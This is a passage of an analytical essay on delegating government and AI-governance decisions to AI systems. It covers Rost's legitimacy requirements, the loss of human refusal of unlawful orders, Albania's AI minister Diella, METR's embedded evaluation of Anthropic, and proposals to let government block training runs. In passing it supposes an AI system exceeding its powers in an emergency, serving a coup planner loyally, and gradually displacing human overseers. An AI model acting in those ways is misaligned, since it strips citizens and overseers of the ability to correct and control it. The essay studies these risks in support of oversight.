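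Keeping the system's role limited may be the hardest part. If it performed well, legislatures might vote to give it more work. In an emergency it might exceed its powers, and people would be grateful enough to approve afterwards. Its tasks would also overlap with others. Verifying a treaty on power stations, for example, could involve judging a country's energy policy. Rost points out that each step could have democratic approval and still leave elected governments with less and less to do.

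One objection is that Rost's argument is circular, because standards that require citizens to understand their government will rule out any government nobody can understand. Rost replies that human institutions get mixed results on the same standards, and that the failures show which assumptions need new theory. This reply is partly persuasive, but the conclusion still depends on how much understanding citizens need. People accept medicines without understanding the chemistry because trials show that the medicines work. Rost allows that an authority's record could justify it, as long as people can assess that record independently.

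The argument is therefore strongest where people can't measure the results themselves. They can check whether an AI system's forecasts of benefit claims came true, but it's far harder to tell whether it struck the right balance between growth and equality over 30 years, especially if it also helped to choose the statistics used to judge it. Rost suggests limiting such systems to work that people can judge by outcomes and having several systems check one another, though shared errors would weaken the checks.

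Rost's follow-up applies the six requirements to existing arrangements. Sentencing tools strain legitimacy, accountability and non-domination, even though one of them, COMPAS, predicts reoffending little better than untrained volunteers do. The US Food and Drug Administration, which had authorised more than 1,250 AI medical devices by early 2025, scores well on accountability because it can examine evidence, question manufacturers and order recalls. So an overseer can be weak because its institutions are poor, as well as because the AI is very capable. Rost acknowledges that six cases, rated by one person, can't separate the two causes.

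### Nobody left to refuse

Leaders also depend on the people who carry out their orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that officials and soldiers sometimes refuse clearly unlawful orders or deliberately work slowly. When South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024, some military commanders refused orders, which Forethought thinks probably prevented a greater catastrophe. If AI systems replace such people, a leader who gives an unlawful order may meet no resistance. The danger would be greater if an AI system were perfectly loyal to someone planning a coup.

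The chance that someone refuses an unlawful order depends on how many people are needed to carry it out, as well as on their courage. Suppose an order needs 50 officers, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is about 92 per cent. If 50 copies of one AI system do the work instead, and all make the same choice, with a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance of any refusal stays at 5 per cent. Real officers influence one another, and one refusal may not be enough to stop the order, but the leader would at least have to worry about it.

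Officials often comply with unlawful orders. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff processed many debt notices without a proper review. An AI system that reliably refused unlawful orders could be a better safeguard, and Forethought supports research on systems that follow the law, not just their instructions. It also says AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they keep records and reason in writing. But somebody has to decide which laws take priority and when an order counts as unlawful. If the leader's office controls those settings, it can remove the safeguard without persuading any officials.

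A commenter on *A Case for Superhuman Governance* raised a similar worry about ordinary government, where ministers need thousands of civil servants to carry out a policy. The author replied that small bureaucracies often behave better than large ones. Both could be right, since a small office that processes claims well might also find it easier to carry out a cruel policy. The case for keeping people is strongest for things only governments may do, such as arresting people, spying on them or using military force. Having a person at the top isn't enough in these cases. Forethought suggests requiring several people to authorise the use of autonomous weapons, limiting how much force one person can command, and sending automatic warnings to outside oversight bodies.

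### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement, the government's buying of goods and services. He promised that public tenders would be completely free of corruption. Diella had started earlier that year as an assistant on the government's website for public services.

The legal position in Albania was less novel, because President Bajram Begaj signed a decree that made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella. If a company loses a tender unfairly, parliament can question Rama, and voters can remove him. Diella is software that can generate an answer, but it has no career to lose and no authority of its own to change the policy.

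Using a machine that can't take bribes doesn't remove the opportunity for bribery, because people still write the tender specifications, choose the data and maintain the software. In December 2025 a court ordered house arrest for the head of the state agency that had developed Diella, while prosecutors investigated suspected tender-rigging at the agency. The investigation proves nothing about Diella's own decisions, but it shows why an anti-corruption system needs independent people to examine those who build and run it.

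### Evaluators who can look but not decide

The companies that develop the most capable AI have begun to let outsiders watch their governance decisions from within. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and compared the idea to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, the kind of access employees have. The team of six has company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings.

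METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR disagreed with the company about whether those models had crossed its early warning threshold, and thought it plausible that they already had.

The dispute shows how much judgement goes into interpreting a number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public August report put the speed-up in its research from AI at less than double. A private version, which METR could read, gave a best estimate just below two but said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

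If an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.2, and the warning line is 2, there is about a 44 per cent chance that the true figure is above the line. An AI system could calculate that instantly. But it couldn't tell Anthropic whether a 44 per cent chance should count as a warning, because that depends on how bad a false alarm would be compared with a missed one. A company that a false alarm would hurt has a reason to interpret the estimate in its own favour, so it helps to have outsiders interpret it too.

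The public can't check METR's reading, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could at least tell readers about the redactions and which conclusions they affected.

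OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced similar agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

None of these evaluators can stop a company from training or releasing a model. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no, because METR is too small, has close social ties to AI companies and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR later published its disagreement, which suggests that the arrangement is more useful than Gyges expected. But the comparison with banks does fail on authority, because a bank supervisor works for a regulator that can impose penalties, whereas METR depends on somebody reading its report and acting on it.

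### Who may block a training run?

In November 2026, Amodei proposed giving that authority to the government. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation that would require the most advanced AI companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept embedded evaluators. The government could block training that was too risky. A company that developed a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

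The plan had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. Sacks had made a more detailed complaint in October about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold Sacks expected would eventually apply to much smaller companies.

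The complaint has some merit. A $5 million risk assessment would take 0.05% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year, but a tenth of the budget of one that spends $50 million. A fixed computing threshold also covers more training runs as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $50 million today will cost about $1.6 million in ten years, and the law will still treat it as the frontier. These are reasons for somebody other than Anthropic to set the threshold and revise it regularly, but they don't justify denying the government the power to block a dangerous training run, since that power would bind Anthropic too.

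Some critics want regulation but don't trust the company promoting it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition creates dangerous incentives, but points out that Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't be left to find the solution.

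*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to a system of approvals. The European Union's strict product liability rules start on 9 December 2026. But liability works much less well for a disaster than for a faulty product that injures a few people, because a company can't pay out more than it owns, so somebody has to be able to say no beforehand.

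Giving the government that power leaves open who would restrain the government. Forethought notes that companies are poorly placed to police how officials use their models, partly because government contracts often forbid them to keep the data. It adds that legislatures often lack access and expertise. An official who blocks a training run should therefore have to publish reasons, as far as security allows, and defend them before a court or a legislative committee. Caputo's administrative law approach suits this well, because the decision would be made by an ordinary official whom others could question and dismiss.

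### Three questions to ask about each decision

How much of a governance decision people should delegate to AI depends partly on whether the decision can be reversed. A company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, other people will have copies that the company can't take back.

The people who live with the result, or their representatives, should also make decisions that settle a conflict between values, such as whether to pay claims faster or make fewer mistakes. AI can help by working out the consequences of each option.

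Finally, a named person should be able to explain the decision in her own words and answer questions about it. If nobody can, that is normally a reason to wait or to choose something simpler. The drawback is that people will sometimes turn down a good proposal because they don't understand it.

| Decision | Is it reversible? | Does it settle a value conflict? | Can a named person explain it? | Who should decide |
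|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to divide up testing time | Yes | Rarely | Yes, from the records | AI, with a person approving large shifts |
| When to run a full evaluation | Yes, unless a danger goes unnoticed | Partly | Yes | AI proposes, a person approves |
| What a test result means | Until somebody acts on it | Often, when the evidence is unclear | Only if she can see the evidence | A person, with outside evaluators |
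| How much risk or error to accept | For the future, but not for people already harmed | Yes | Yes | An accountable official, within limits that elected bodies set |
| Releasing a model on the company's servers | Mostly | Yes | Yes, if she understands the tests | A named executive, subject to a regulator |
| Publishing a model's weights | No | Yes | Yes, but she can't foresee every use | A named executive, after outside review |
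| Pausing a system in an emergency | Usually | Little, if the pause is short | Yes, afterwards | AI or a person |
| Restarting it | Not always | Yes | She must be able to | A person |
| Blocking a training run | Yes, though delay has costs | Yes | She must be able to | A public official, subject to review |
| Using force against people | Often not | Yes | She must be able to | People at every level of command |
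| Replacing human overseers with AI | Less and less, as skills disappear | Yes | Yes | An elected body or board, for a fixed period |

An automatic check can be allowed to pause the benefits software, but a person should decide whether to restart it, because the risks differ. The check can halt the software in a second, before a manager has read the warning. If the alarm was false, the agency loses only some time, provided it has another way to pay people's rent. Restarting the software exposes claimants to whatever set off the alarm, so a person should first find out what that was.

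Replacing human overseers is the easiest of these decisions to make without noticing. An agency may hand one checking task to software this year and another the next, each time for a good reason, until nobody on the staff can do the work or recognise when the software is doing it badly. If approval for each replacement lasted only a fixed period, say two years, managers would have to argue for it again while some of the people who used to do the job were still there to disagree.
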